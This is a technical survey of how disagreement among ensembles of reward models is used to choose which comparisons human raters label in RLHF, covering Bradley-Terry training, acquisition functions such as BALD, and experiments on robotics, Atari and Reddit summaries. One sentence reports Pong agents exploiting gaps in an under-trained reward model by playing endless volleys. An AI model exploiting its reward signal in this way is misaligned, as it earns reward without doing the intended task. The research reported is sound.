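# Using disagreement among reward models to choose which comparisons people label

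## How reward models learn from comparisons and how disagreement picks the next one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. It is used for tasks such as summarizing a text or giving advice, where no program can check whether an answer is right but a reader can usually tell which of two answers is better. Raters compare pairs of responses, a separate network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Because raters' time is expensive, researchers have looked for ways to choose the pairs from which the reward model will learn most. One way, in use since 2017, is to train several reward models and show raters the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most.

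### From comparisons to a trained policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games using people's choices between short segments of behavior. They needed feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the same approach to train a language model to summarize Reddit posts.

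For each post, Stiennon and colleagues sampled summaries from the language model in training (the policy), its initial version, and some baseline models, and they also included the summary that the post's author had written. A comparison is a prompt with two responses, in this case a post and two summaries. A rater reads the post and both summaries and says which summary is better, and that answer is the comparison's label.

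Next comes the reward model. It starts as a copy of a language model, the backbone, with a small, randomly initialized head on top that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. To get from such numbers to a prediction about raters, researchers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ is

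$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2.2 points gives 0.9. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the response that the rater chose and $y_l$ for the other, the loss is

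$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big),$$

where the average runs over all labeled comparisons.

Two properties of this loss matter for choosing what to label. First, a label pushes the score difference in proportion to one minus the probability the model already gave the rater's choice. If that probability was 0.99, the label changes almost nothing, so labels on obvious pairs are mostly wasted. Second, the loss depends only on score differences, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves every prediction unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point after training by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

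Finally the policy trains by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as its reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is its starting point and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy's responses varied. It also keeps them close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores are unreliable elsewhere. The new policy can then supply responses for another round of labeling. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later alternative, needs the same labels but trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

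### Why the labels are the costly part

The method asks people to choose between answers rather than write them because judging is easier than writing, but collecting many comparisons still takes a lot of time and money. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimate that 100,000 comparisons, roughly the scale of the summarization project, would take more than four years of full-time work at five minutes each. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, says a typical contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, and that the data arrives in batches, with much of the first batches thrown away while buyer and vendor work out what they want. Rushing the raters doesn't solve the problem, because it can make their judgments less reliable. Gleave and Irving recall an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and ended up with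 a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. Its researchers attributed this to raters under time pressure, who had come to favor copied text as a quick sign of accuracy.

Responses cost little to generate compared with human labels. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual practice, which is to take between a thousand and a hundred thousand prompts, sample a dozen or a few dozen responses to each, and pick two of them at random for the rater to compare. Ten thousand prompts with twelve responses each already give 660,000 possible comparisons. People won't label all of them, so some rule has to select which ones to label, and random selection is the baseline that any more sophisticated rule has to beat.

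### Uncertainty that a label can remove

A reward model can predict a probability near 0.5 either because raters are split or because it has not yet learned what they prefer, so the obvious rule of labeling the comparisons it is least sure about selects both kinds. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives an example of each kind of comparison from the Reddit data. Twenty-two raters compared two summaries of a post about a road trip across the United States, one of which also mentioned that the writer wanted advice on the route. Eleven chose each summary. For a post by someone dating a married man, all 22 raters chose the same summary. A half-trained reward model might well predict 0.5 for both posts. One or two labels would do much to correct the prediction for the second post, but another hundred would not change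 the prediction for the road trip post, because it is already right.

Statisticians call the doubt about the road trip aleatoric uncertainty. It comes from variation among the raters and remains however many labels are collected. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or training, and more labels could remove it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a widely cited introduction to the distinction. The label on a pure toss-up is random, so a network that fits it learns noise. Gleave and Irving add that in preference data the aleatoric part varies greatly between comparisons and is often large enough to mask the epistemic part. Choosing comparisons by total uncertainty alone will therefore tend to send raters the toss-ups.

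To test how useful contested comparisons are, Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons each: those on which raters agreed most, those on which they agreed least, a random sample, and a set that matched the spread of agreement in the full data. The low-agreement set gave clearly the worst reward model. The set with the full spread gave the best, ahead of the near-unanimous set, so contested comparisons have some value when mixed with others. Presumably many of the unanimous comparisons are too easy to teach the model much.

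How much uncertainty is reducible depends on how people collect the data and which labels they can get. Gooding and Mansoor report that researchers on the summarization project agreed on 65 to 80 percent of comparisons when working separately, depending on difficulty, and on about 95 percent after discussing them. Some disagreement that looks like an irreducible difference of taste therefore comes from haste or ambiguous instructions. Young (2026) proves a related point in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In Young's construction, every training example comes from a region where the labels carry no information about a hidden fact, but the prediction of interest lies in another region, where that fact determines the answer. No amount of further data from the first region helps, but a single observation from the second settles the question. A reward model for medical advice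 could have a similar problem if its pool of comparisons contained only news summaries.

### Three scores for a candidate comparison

A single network's output of 0.5 doesn't show which kind of uncertainty produced it, but comparing several networks can give a hint. Suppose an ensemble has $M$ reward models, and member $m$ predicts probability $p_m$ that the first response wins. If the members have learned the same task but still give different predictions, the labels collected so far do not determine the answer. If they all predict 0.5, they agree that the two responses are equally likely to win.

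Ensemble members must differ from one another in some way. Gleave and Irving gave each one a different random head and a different resampling of the labels, then trained the whole network. Another design takes less compute because it puts many small heads on one frozen backbone, which training does not change. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) is a recent example. An ensemble is also the simplest case of an epistemic neural network, which has an extra random input whose effect on the output represents epistemic uncertainty.

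The rule that turns the members' predictions into a ranking of candidates is the acquisition function. Write $\bar p$ for the mean of the members' probabilities and $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ for the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, compare several such functions, and three of them recur in work on reward models:

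$$\text{Entropy} = h(\bar p)$$

$$\text{Variance} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (p_m - \bar p)^2$$

$$\text{BALD} = h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} h(p_m)$$

Entropy measures total uncertainty regardless of how much the members differ, while variance measures their disagreement directly. BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) subtracts the members' average uncertainty, an estimate of the aleatoric part, from the total. A comparison therefore scores high when the ensemble is undecided but each member is confident. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) introduced BALD and applied it to pairwise preferences.

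The idea goes back to query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in 1992. Their method draws several models that all fit the labels so far, has each model vote on every candidate, and selects the candidate with the most evenly split vote for labeling. Houlsby and colleagues point out that BALD with a finite set of models is the same procedure with probabilities in place of votes, so an uncertain prediction counts less than a confident one.

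Five members and two comparisons are enough to see the scores come apart.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' probabilities | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 |
| Mean probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the mean | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Variance | 0 | 0.128 |
| Mean of the members' entropies | 1 bit | 0.58 bits |
| BALD | 0 | 0.42 bits |

Entropy ranks the two pairs equally, while variance and BALD both rank pair B higher and give pair A a score of zero. The 0.42 bits are the information that a label on pair B provides about which of the five members is right. If each member starts with a 20 percent chance of being right and the rater prefers the first response in pair B, Bayes' rule raises the two members that predicted 0.9 to 36 percent each, lowers the two that predicted 0.1 to 4 percent each, and leaves the undecided one at 20. The entropy over the five members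 drops from 2.32 bits to 1.90, a gain of 0.42, and by symmetry the opposite label would bring the same gain. On pair A, every member gave the observed label the same probability, so all five stay at 20 percent whichever response the rater prefers.

Variance and BALD do not always rank comparisons the same way. Two members with probabilities of 0.41 and 0.59 have the same variance as two with 0.81 and 0.99, but BALD is about 0.02 bits for the first pair and 0.08 for the second. BALD is higher for the second pair because a given gap in probability is a larger disagreement near certainty. One member gives the less favored response about a one in five chance of winning, while the other gives it one in a hundred. The measure of disagreement also depends on which quantity is compared across members. *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses the standard deviation of the members' scores for a single response.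 Since the Bradley-Terry loss leaves each member's zero point free, part of that spread can be a constant offset that would cancel in any comparison.

These calculations assume that the ensemble members are a fair sample of the reward models consistent with the labels, which is not guaranteed. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) notes that people often use BALD with models that don't learn by Bayesian updating, such as networks trained by gradient descent. It also objects that BALD favors information about a model's parameters, whether or not that information bears on the inputs of interest. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that BALD only estimates how much predictive uncertainty unlimited data would remove, and that the estimate can be far off, though BALD is still useful as a rough guide to how the next label will change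 the parameters. Young finds that in one idealized training regime, ensemble members converge on the same prediction even though real uncertainty remains. In another, their disagreement is noise left over from random initialization, and a training setting determines its scale. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether disagreement among actual reward models points to their errors.

### What there is to choose from

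Most experiments on this question take one of two forms. In pool-based selection, the comparisons already exist, usually with labels that the experimenters hide until the acquisition function selects those comparisons. This is cheap, uses real human judgments, and can be repeated by anyone with a different selection rule. But Gleave and Irving observe that the best comparison to label may not be in the pool, so a pool-based test can understate the benefit of active selection.

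The alternative is to build pairs from newly generated responses. The policy produces several answers to a prompt, the reward models score them, and the acquisition function selects which two the rater will see. One such rule, double Thompson sampling, draws two reward models at random and pairs the response that each ranks highest. These new pairs have no existing labels, so experimenters often use a simulated rater, a large reward model or language model that answers in place of people. Their results then depend on how closely the simulated rater resembles real ones, including how real raters split when two responses are about equally good.

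A selection rule can choose prompts, responses, or both. If each prompt comes with two fixed responses, the rule can choose prompts on subjects where the reward model is weak. If the prompts are fixed, the rule can choose which responses to compare, which determines how informative each prompt's label will be. Twelve responses to a single prompt give 66 pairs, some nearly identical and some with an obvious winner. Scheid and colleagues select from every pair under every prompt. They also point out that it is impractical to wait for a rater's answer before picking the next pair, so a rule has to choose a whole batch using only the labels collected before it.

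### How to tell whether selection helped

The quickest test is the reward model's accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of training in which it gives the higher score to the response the rater chose. Researchers on the summarization project agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. If two raters drawn independently agree that often, no model can predict a single rater's label more than about 84 percent of the time, which leaves little room for any selection rule to show a gain. Some papers instead report likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label. Unlike accuracy, likelihood penalizes false confidence. On the road-trip comparison, predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 are each right half the time, but the average loss (the negative of that logarithm) is 0.69 for the first and 2.3 for the second.

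A better reward model is only a means to a good policy, though. Lambert calls its accuracy a "proxy for a proxy", because training optimizes the prediction of people's choices rather than the quality of the policy. A more direct measure is the win rate, which is how often raters prefer the responses of a policy trained on the reward model to some fixed alternative. Stiennon and colleagues found that a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human feedback, beat the reference summaries 61 percent of the time, against 43 percent for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate them. Other factors also affect win rates, however. The feedback-trained model's summaries were longer, and correcting for length reduced their advantage by about five points. Reinforcement learning also adds noise, which can hide a modest difference between two sets of labels.

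Label efficiency measures how many labels one method needs to match the performance another reaches with a given number. Houlsby and colleagues counted how many more labels each rival method needed than BALD to reach 97.5 percent of the performance available from the entire pool. Claims such as "the same accuracy with half the labels" are of this type, and they need some care because learning curves flatten. If random selection takes a reward model from 70 percent accuracy at 20,000 labels to 71 percent at 40,000, then a rule that reaches 71 percent at 20,000 has halved the labels needed, which can equally be described as a gain of one percentage point at 20,000 labels. With a curve that flat, a lucky random seed or a poorly tuned baseline can produce the same apparent saving, so repeated runs and a well-tuned random baseline matter as much as the size of the reported saving.

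## The first experiments, in Atari games and simulated robotics

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without showing them the score. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the clip in which better things happened. They could also call a tie or say they couldn't tell, and the researchers discarded the comparison if they couldn't tell. Raters took three to five seconds per answer on average. Each task needed several hundred to several thousand answers. The researchers used an ensemble of reward models to decide which pairs of clips to show.

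### How the ensemble chose the clips

The agent kept acting while the reward models trained, so new clips arrived all the time. Selection went as follows:

1. The researchers took short clips from the agent's behavior.
2. They drew random pairs of these clips, ten times as many as they meant to show to raters.
3. Each of three reward models predicted which clip in a pair a rater would prefer. A clip's score was the sum of the model's rewards over the whole clip, and the Bradley-Terry model turned the two sums into a probability.
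4. The researchers calculated the variance of the three predictions for each pair and sent the pairs with the highest variance to the raters.
5. The new answers joined the earlier ones, and the reward models went on training.

The members differed partly because they trained on different data. Once raters had given $n$ labels, each member's training set was $n$ random draws from those labels with replacement, so some labels appeared several times and others not at all. The chance that a member never draws a particular label is $(1-1/n)^n$, which is close to $1/e$, or 37 percent. With 700 labels, a member would train on about 440 different ones. The ensemble also supplied the agent's reward, which was the average of the three members' outputs after rescaling.

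An ensemble of three reward models gives only a rough measure of disagreement. Predictions of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 have a variance of 0.096, but if the third model had predicted 0.8, the variance would be 0.002, so one model's prediction can determine whether raters see the pair. The researchers called the rule "a crude approximation" and added that "in some tasks it actually impairs performance". They would have preferred to rank pairs by the expected value of the information in the answer, but left that to future work.

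### The test against random queries

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out what each contributed. One version kept the three reward models but picked pairs at random, so comparing it with the full system shows the effect of selecting pairs by disagreement. Another version used a single reward model and random pairs, so comparing it with the first version shows the effect of averaging three models. A program replaced the raters and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Each run used 700 labels on the robotics tasks and 5,500 on the Atari games.

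The robotics tasks were Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah, Ant, Reacher, Pendulum and Double Pendulum, and the games were BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Clarke (2019) reports that selection by disagreement beat random queries on some tasks, made no significant difference on others and did worse on the rest. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, Clarke's Oxford master's dissertation, aimed to explain these mixed results. The 2017 paper has only learning curves for this test, and its text does not name the tasks on which selection by disagreement did worse than random queries.

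Some of the differences between tasks may be noise. The curves average five runs on each robotics task and three on each game, whereas Clarke later needed 40 runs to get a usable standard error on CartPole, a far simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart. The rule also had no control over part of the data. On the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained agent at the very start, when the reward models had learned little or nothing and disagreed mostly because of their random starting weights.

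The timing of the labels had a clearer effect than the choice of pairs. When the researchers collected all the labels at the beginning, the reward models captured only part of the true reward, and the agents exploited the gap. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they played endless volleys.

Collecting fewer labels would not have saved much money. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels cost about $36, for five hours of work at the US minimum wage, so halving the number of labels would have saved about $18. The computing for the training run cost about $25.

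In the follow-up project, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) dropped the ensemble rule and chose clips uniformly at random, because selecting by disagreement had not improved on random choice and had slowed the updates to the reward model. They still thought that selection by uncertainty would be ideal. Showing the agent recordings of people playing did save labels in their experiments, typically halving the human time needed for a given level of performance.

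### Explanations for the mixed results

Clarke listed seven possible causes, several of which came up again in later work on language models. The 2017 system never restarted its reward models, so they had trained much longer on old labels than on new ones, and their uncertainty about recent clips could be misleading. It also requested labels in batches, starting with a batch of 500 comparisons on Atari. The highest-scoring pairs in a batch may each be informative but largely repeat one another.

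Another possible cause was the tenfold pool of candidates. An agent produces far too many pairs of clips to score, and a random sample can miss the important ones. If one pair in a thousand shows an instructive event, a sample of 500 candidates will leave the acquisition function with no such pair to select about 60 percent of the time.

Finally, the task may be too easy. If a few dozen labels on randomly chosen comparisons are enough to train a good reward model, choosing comparisons by disagreement won't help, especially since the ensemble's uncertainty estimates are least reliable at the start.

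In the first CartPole experiment, Clarke used an ensemble of five reward models to compare random selection with four acquisition functions, including entropy and BALD. He found no significant differences among them. After testing seven possible explanations, he concluded that the benefit of active selection depends on how many labels the reward model needs and how often the agent produces informative behavior, both of which vary with the task. He also noted that active selection had worked earlier in a driving simulator, where the reward was a weighted sum of five hand-built features. A learner can properly track its uncertainty about five weights, but this is much harder for a neural network.

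### PEBBLE and B-Pref

Two papers from Berkeley in 2021 reported more controlled tests. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) presented a training method that gets more out of each label. The agent first seeks out unfamiliar states without any reward, so that the first clips raters see are varied. Later, whenever the reward model changes, the method recalculates the rewards for all the agent's past experience so that the agent can learn from it again.

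The researchers compared uniform random selection, disagreement among three reward models, and the entropy of the predicted preference, with ten runs of each. Both disagreement and entropy beat uniform selection with 1,400 labels on Quadruped, in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. Neither helped on Walker and Cheetah, which are simpler. The pattern was similar for a simulated robot arm. The selection method made little difference when the arm had to close a drawer or open a window, but disagreement and entropy generally did better on the other four tasks: opening a door, opening a drawer, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. This fits Clarke's conclusion that selection can help only when a task needs a fair number of labels.

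Lee and colleagues' experiments are weaker evidence for ensembles in particular. They reported no winner between disagreement and entropy, which needs only one reward model, and they used entropy as the default in their other experiments. Entropy probably did well partly because a program supplied the labels and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Such labels have no aleatoric uncertainty, so choosing comparisons by entropy couldn't waste labels on questions that divide people.

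The second paper, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), addressed the problem of the perfect rater with a benchmark of simulated raters that make various kinds of errors. One gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, one chooses at random with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry model, and one gives more weight to the end of a clip. Others skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything good, or declare a tie when the rewards are close.

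They tested six selection rules on Quadruped, again with three reward models and ten runs:

| Rule | How it chose pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | At random | Baseline |
| Disagreement | Highest variance across the three members | Better than uniform |
| Entropy | Highest entropy of a single model's prediction | Better than uniform |
| Coverage | Pairs spread as widely as possible over the states in the clips | No better than uniform, and slower |
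| Disagreement, then coverage | A shortlist by variance, then the most widely spread pairs on it | Worse than disagreement or entropy alone |
| Entropy, then coverage | A shortlist by entropy, then the most widely spread pairs on it | Worse than disagreement or entropy alone |

So disagreement had a real advantage here, but it was on the one walking task where the PEBBLE experiments had already found one. The comparison did not include the benchmark's other three tasks.

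Lee and colleagues also found that, with the rater that declares ties, disagreement and entropy selected more tied pairs than the other rules did, and the agents still earned higher returns. The warning about toss-ups doesn't apply to these pairs, because a tie from this rater means exactly that two clips have nearly the same reward, and it trains the model to give them equal scores. It would take many forced choices to convey the same information.

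People did not supply the labels in any of these comparisons between selection rules, but they did teach the PEBBLE agents some new behaviors. The one-legged Hopper robot learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, whereas Christiano and colleagues had used 900 for a series of backflips. The two projects differed in too many ways for a fair comparison, but the earlier one already selected by disagreement, so most of the reduction presumably came from better exploration and the reuse of old experience rather than from selection.

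A more basic objection to the rule is that choosing comparisons to improve the reward model as a whole does not necessarily improve the agent, as Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. For example, three reward models may disagree sharply about a way of walking that the agent gave up long ago, and resolving that disagreement would have little effect on what the agent does next. The expected value of information would account for this, but calculating it requires predicting everything the agent might do after retraining, which is infeasible. A later method, *DUO*, therefore looks for pairs that are diverse, uncertain and drawn from the agent's current policy.

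### Small networks with different starting weights

The reward models in all these experiments were small and trained from scratch. For the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues used networks with two layers of 64 units. For Atari, they used four small convolutional layers followed by a layer of 64 units. PEBBLE and B-Pref used three layers of 256 units. Training three or five such networks takes little compute, and each can start from its own random weights.

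Those random starts make disagreement informative. Before training, three such networks give unrelated scores to the same clip. Training on each label brings them closer to agreement on the clips it compares and on similar ones. On clips unlike any that raters have judged, the scores still depend heavily on the starting weights, so the networks disagree.

Reward models for language, by contrast, start from pretrained weights. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, built theirs on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. If they had trained three of these, all three would have started with the same weights except for the roughly 1,280 in each model's head.

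### How the first language-model projects chose their comparisons

Ziegler and colleagues described a method with one reward model and randomly drawn responses, so they did not select comparisons by disagreement, although their team included three of the 2017 paper's six authors. For each prompt, they sampled four responses from the language model, and a rater picked the best. Showing four responses instead of two made better use of the time the rater spent reading the prompt.

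They still collected labels during training. As the policy changed, they sampled new responses from it for people to label and retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting from the original language model with a new, randomly initialized layer on top. On Reddit summaries, raters preferred the resulting policy 71 percent of the time over one trained only on labels for the original model's responses. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a text in a positive tone, collecting labels during training made no difference.

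Stiennon and colleagues went back to pairs, which varied because they came from the mix of sources described above. Their description of the method also includes no ensemble or disagreement rule. They sent raters large batches and retrained the reward model on everything collected so far, adjusting their data collection as the project went on.

Stiennon and colleagues were mainly concerned with the quality of the labels. In the 2019 project, the researchers had agreed with the hired raters on only 46 percent of four-way choices between Reddit summaries, where guessing would give 25 percent, and with each other on about 60 percent. Stiennon and colleagues gave raters detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback, and reached 77 percent agreement between researchers and raters on pairs. In most of the control experiments, by contrast, simulated raters gave perfect answers.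 When Gleave and Irving tried selecting comparisons by disagreement on summaries in 2022, the evidence for the method still came from simulated robots. They found it no better than random selection.

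## A test on summaries where disagreement did no better than random selection

Gleave and Irving ran a pool-based test on the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The pool contained 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They used another 50,719 as the test set, and 2,284 comparisons between summaries of news articles to check whether the results held for another kind of text.

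### Members, weights and four selection rules

Each reward model began as a copy of a language model with 417 million parameters, a small version of DeepMind's Gopher, with its own random head. The training data also varied. A coin flip set each label's weight to 0 or 2 separately for each model, and that weight stayed fixed in later passes over the data. Each model therefore ignored about half of the labels, and any two models shared about half of their training data.

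At each step, the procedure drew 16 comparisons at random from the pool and revealed the label of one of them. It stopped at 4,096 labels, or 4.4 percent of the pool. Gleave and Irving compared four ways of choosing among the 16:

| Rule | Which comparison gets the label |
|---|---|
| Random | Any of the 16 |
| Uncertainty | The one whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5 |
| Thompson | The one to which a randomly drawn member gives the highest reward |
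| Variance | The one on which the members' probabilities vary most |

Thompson sampling comes from problems such as choosing between slot machines, where a learner has to collect reward while finding out which machine pays best. Training a reward model from a fixed pool doesn't require collecting reward, and there is no obvious reason why a comparison with a highly rated summary should be more useful for training than any other. The variance rule was therefore the main test of whether disagreement helps.

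### No significant gain over random selection

None of the three rules significantly beat random selection on the test set, a separate validation set or the news summaries. This was true with both 1,024 and 4,096 labels. Each rule had five runs with different random seeds.

Five runs could probably have revealed only a large gain. After training on the full pool, the 417-million-parameter model predicted raters' choices on the test set 61.8 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 3 points. That is less than 12 points better than guessing, with more than 20 times the 4,096 labels allowed in the active-learning runs. Any gain from choosing labels well had to fall within that range. If the active-learning runs varied about as much as the full-data runs, a gain of one or two points would have been indistinguishable from random variation, though matching it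 could take thousands of extra labels. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large saving in labels on this dataset, but weak evidence against a modest one.

Gleave and Irving also caution that the pool was fixed and the task was narrow. Every comparison was between two summaries, so a random sample may cover the task well, which would be less likely for open-ended conversation. They suggest estimating the best result that any selection rule could achieve, for example by greedily picking the comparisons that most improve accuracy on held-out data. Without that estimate, it is unclear how much better than random selection any rule could have done. The top-ranked comparisons may also have been redundant, a problem that some later methods address directly.

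### Testing the estimates against an oracle

Active selection can fail because the uncertainty estimates are bad, the acquisition function uses good estimates poorly, or all the comparisons are about equally informative. Gleave and Irving ran a second experiment without selection to examine the estimates on their own.

The researchers first trained a reward model on the full set of human labels and made it the oracle, a simulated rater whose preferences they knew exactly. If the oracle gave one summary a 70 percent chance of winning, the label favored that summary with 70 percent probability. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the comparisons, using these labels. This let them check the ensemble's prediction for every comparison against the true probability, which researchers can only guess at from human labels because they see just one rater's choice.

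They measured the gap between the two with the KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions match and grows as they move apart. For disagreement, they used the variance of the members' probabilities, as in the variance rule. They then ranked the comparisons by disagreement and by error and calculated the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's correlation). A value of 0 would mean that disagreement gives no indication of where the errors are, and 1 would mean that the rankings are identical.

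The correlation was 0.25 with three members and rose to at most 0.36 with 42. Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so disagreement accounted for at most 13 percent of the variance in the error rankings. Larger models did slightly better. Bootstrapping the labels seemed to help a little, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gleave and Irving concluded that active selection failed largely because the uncertainty estimates were poor.

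Even perfect uncertainty estimates would not produce a correlation of 1, so 0.36 is not as bad as it looks. An estimate gives the likely size of an error, and a prediction with a large uncertainty can still be almost right. In *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) simulated this for predictions of chemical properties by drawing each error from a normal distribution with exactly the stated uncertainty. The rank correlation was about 0.55 when the uncertainties covered a wide range, but only 0.31 when the largest was three times the smallest. They recommend comparing any observed correlation with a simulated one. *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (2024) also advises against using the correlation alone to validate or compare methods when there is no simulated value to compare it with.

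Gleave and Irving did not calculate a reference value, so their ensemble may have been closer to the attainable maximum than 13 percent suggests. But their oracle was a reward model, whose preferences are probably easier for similar networks to learn than human preferences, so disagreement might be an even weaker guide to errors in predicting what human raters prefer.

The experiment also does not rule out the acquisition function as a cause. Gleave and Irving thought it unlikely to be the main one because the same variance rule had worked for Christiano and colleagues, by their reading in about three quarters of the robotics and Atari tasks. But Clarke read those results as more mixed, and Ibarz and colleagues dropped the rule. Gleave and Irving did not try BALD, which estimates expected information gain, and newer evidence suggests that the choice of function matters. *Subspace Inference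 Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of estimating uncertainty in small reward models for 12 simulated control tasks. All five beat random selection when they were used to select comparisons by expected information gain, but the two best methods no longer did when selecting by variance or entropy.

### How predictions can be calibrated while disagreement misses the errors

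The ensemble's total uncertainty was well calibrated. Gleave and Irving sorted the predictions of models trained on the full dataset into ten groups by confidence and found that the share of correct predictions in each group was close to the models' confidence. Even so, the ensemble gave little indication of where its errors were.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) explains how this can happen with a model that can't distinguish between two coins with opposite biases. The model gives heads a 50 percent chance for both. Heads come up half the time overall, so the model is calibrated, but it is wrong about each coin.

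The same thing can happen with summaries. Suppose raters would choose the first summary 90 percent of the time in half of a group of comparisons and 10 percent of the time in the other half, and every member of an ensemble predicts 0.5 for all of them. The predictions are calibrated, and the members agree completely. For a comparison in which a rater prefers the first summary with probability $q$, write $y$ for the label (1 if the rater chooses the first summary, otherwise 0). The average squared error of the members splits into three parts:

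$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-p_m)^2\big] = \underbrace{q(1-q)}_{\text{rater noise}} + \underbrace{(q-\bar p)^2}_{\text{shared error}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

In the example, the rater noise is 0.09, the shared error is 0.16 and the disagreement is 0. The usual estimate of the noise, the average of $p_m(1-p_m)$, is 0.25. This equals the true noise plus the shared error, so a mistake that a better reward model could avoid looks like a difference of opinion among raters.

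Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that, in all ensembles and related methods, errors common to the members inflate the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty and are missing from the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. They demonstrate this with regression, but their argument covers any standard loss.

One label per comparison is not enough to detect the difference without further assumptions, as Johnson and colleagues explain and *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) confirms, but a second label makes it detectable. Two independent raters would both choose the first summary 81 percent of the time in one half of the example and 1 percent of the time in the other, or 41 percent on average. If every comparison were a true toss-up, the average would be only 25 percent. The gap of 0.16 is the shared error that the ensemble missed. Johnson and colleagues use this effect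 by training a model on pairs of answers to the same question and measuring how much its prediction of one answer improves when it is given the other.

This takes at least two labels per comparison, but Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one so they could cover more comparisons. They knew this made the labels somewhat less reliable. Where they had enough labels to take the majority choice of three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72 to 77 percent.

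### Rater disagreement as an explanation

Gleave and Irving suggest that the uncertainty rule failed because it favored comparisons with no clear winner. In many datasets, aleatoric uncertainty is about the same for every example, so ranking examples by total uncertainty gives much the same order as ranking them by epistemic uncertainty. But aleatoric uncertainty varies across the summary comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters agreed with researchers about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons, such as two random samples from the same policy, and about 85 percent of the time on the easiest, such as a sample against the post author's own summary.

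Given the same disagreement about scores, the variance rule favors comparisons that the ensemble considers close, even though it was supposed to avoid toss-ups. The rule measures differences in probability, and the logistic function is steepest in the middle. A small spread $s$ in the members' score differences becomes a variance of about $[p(1-p)]^2 s^2$ in their probabilities, where $p$ is the average prediction. The same spread therefore produces almost eight times as much variance when $p$ is 0.5 as when it is 0.9.

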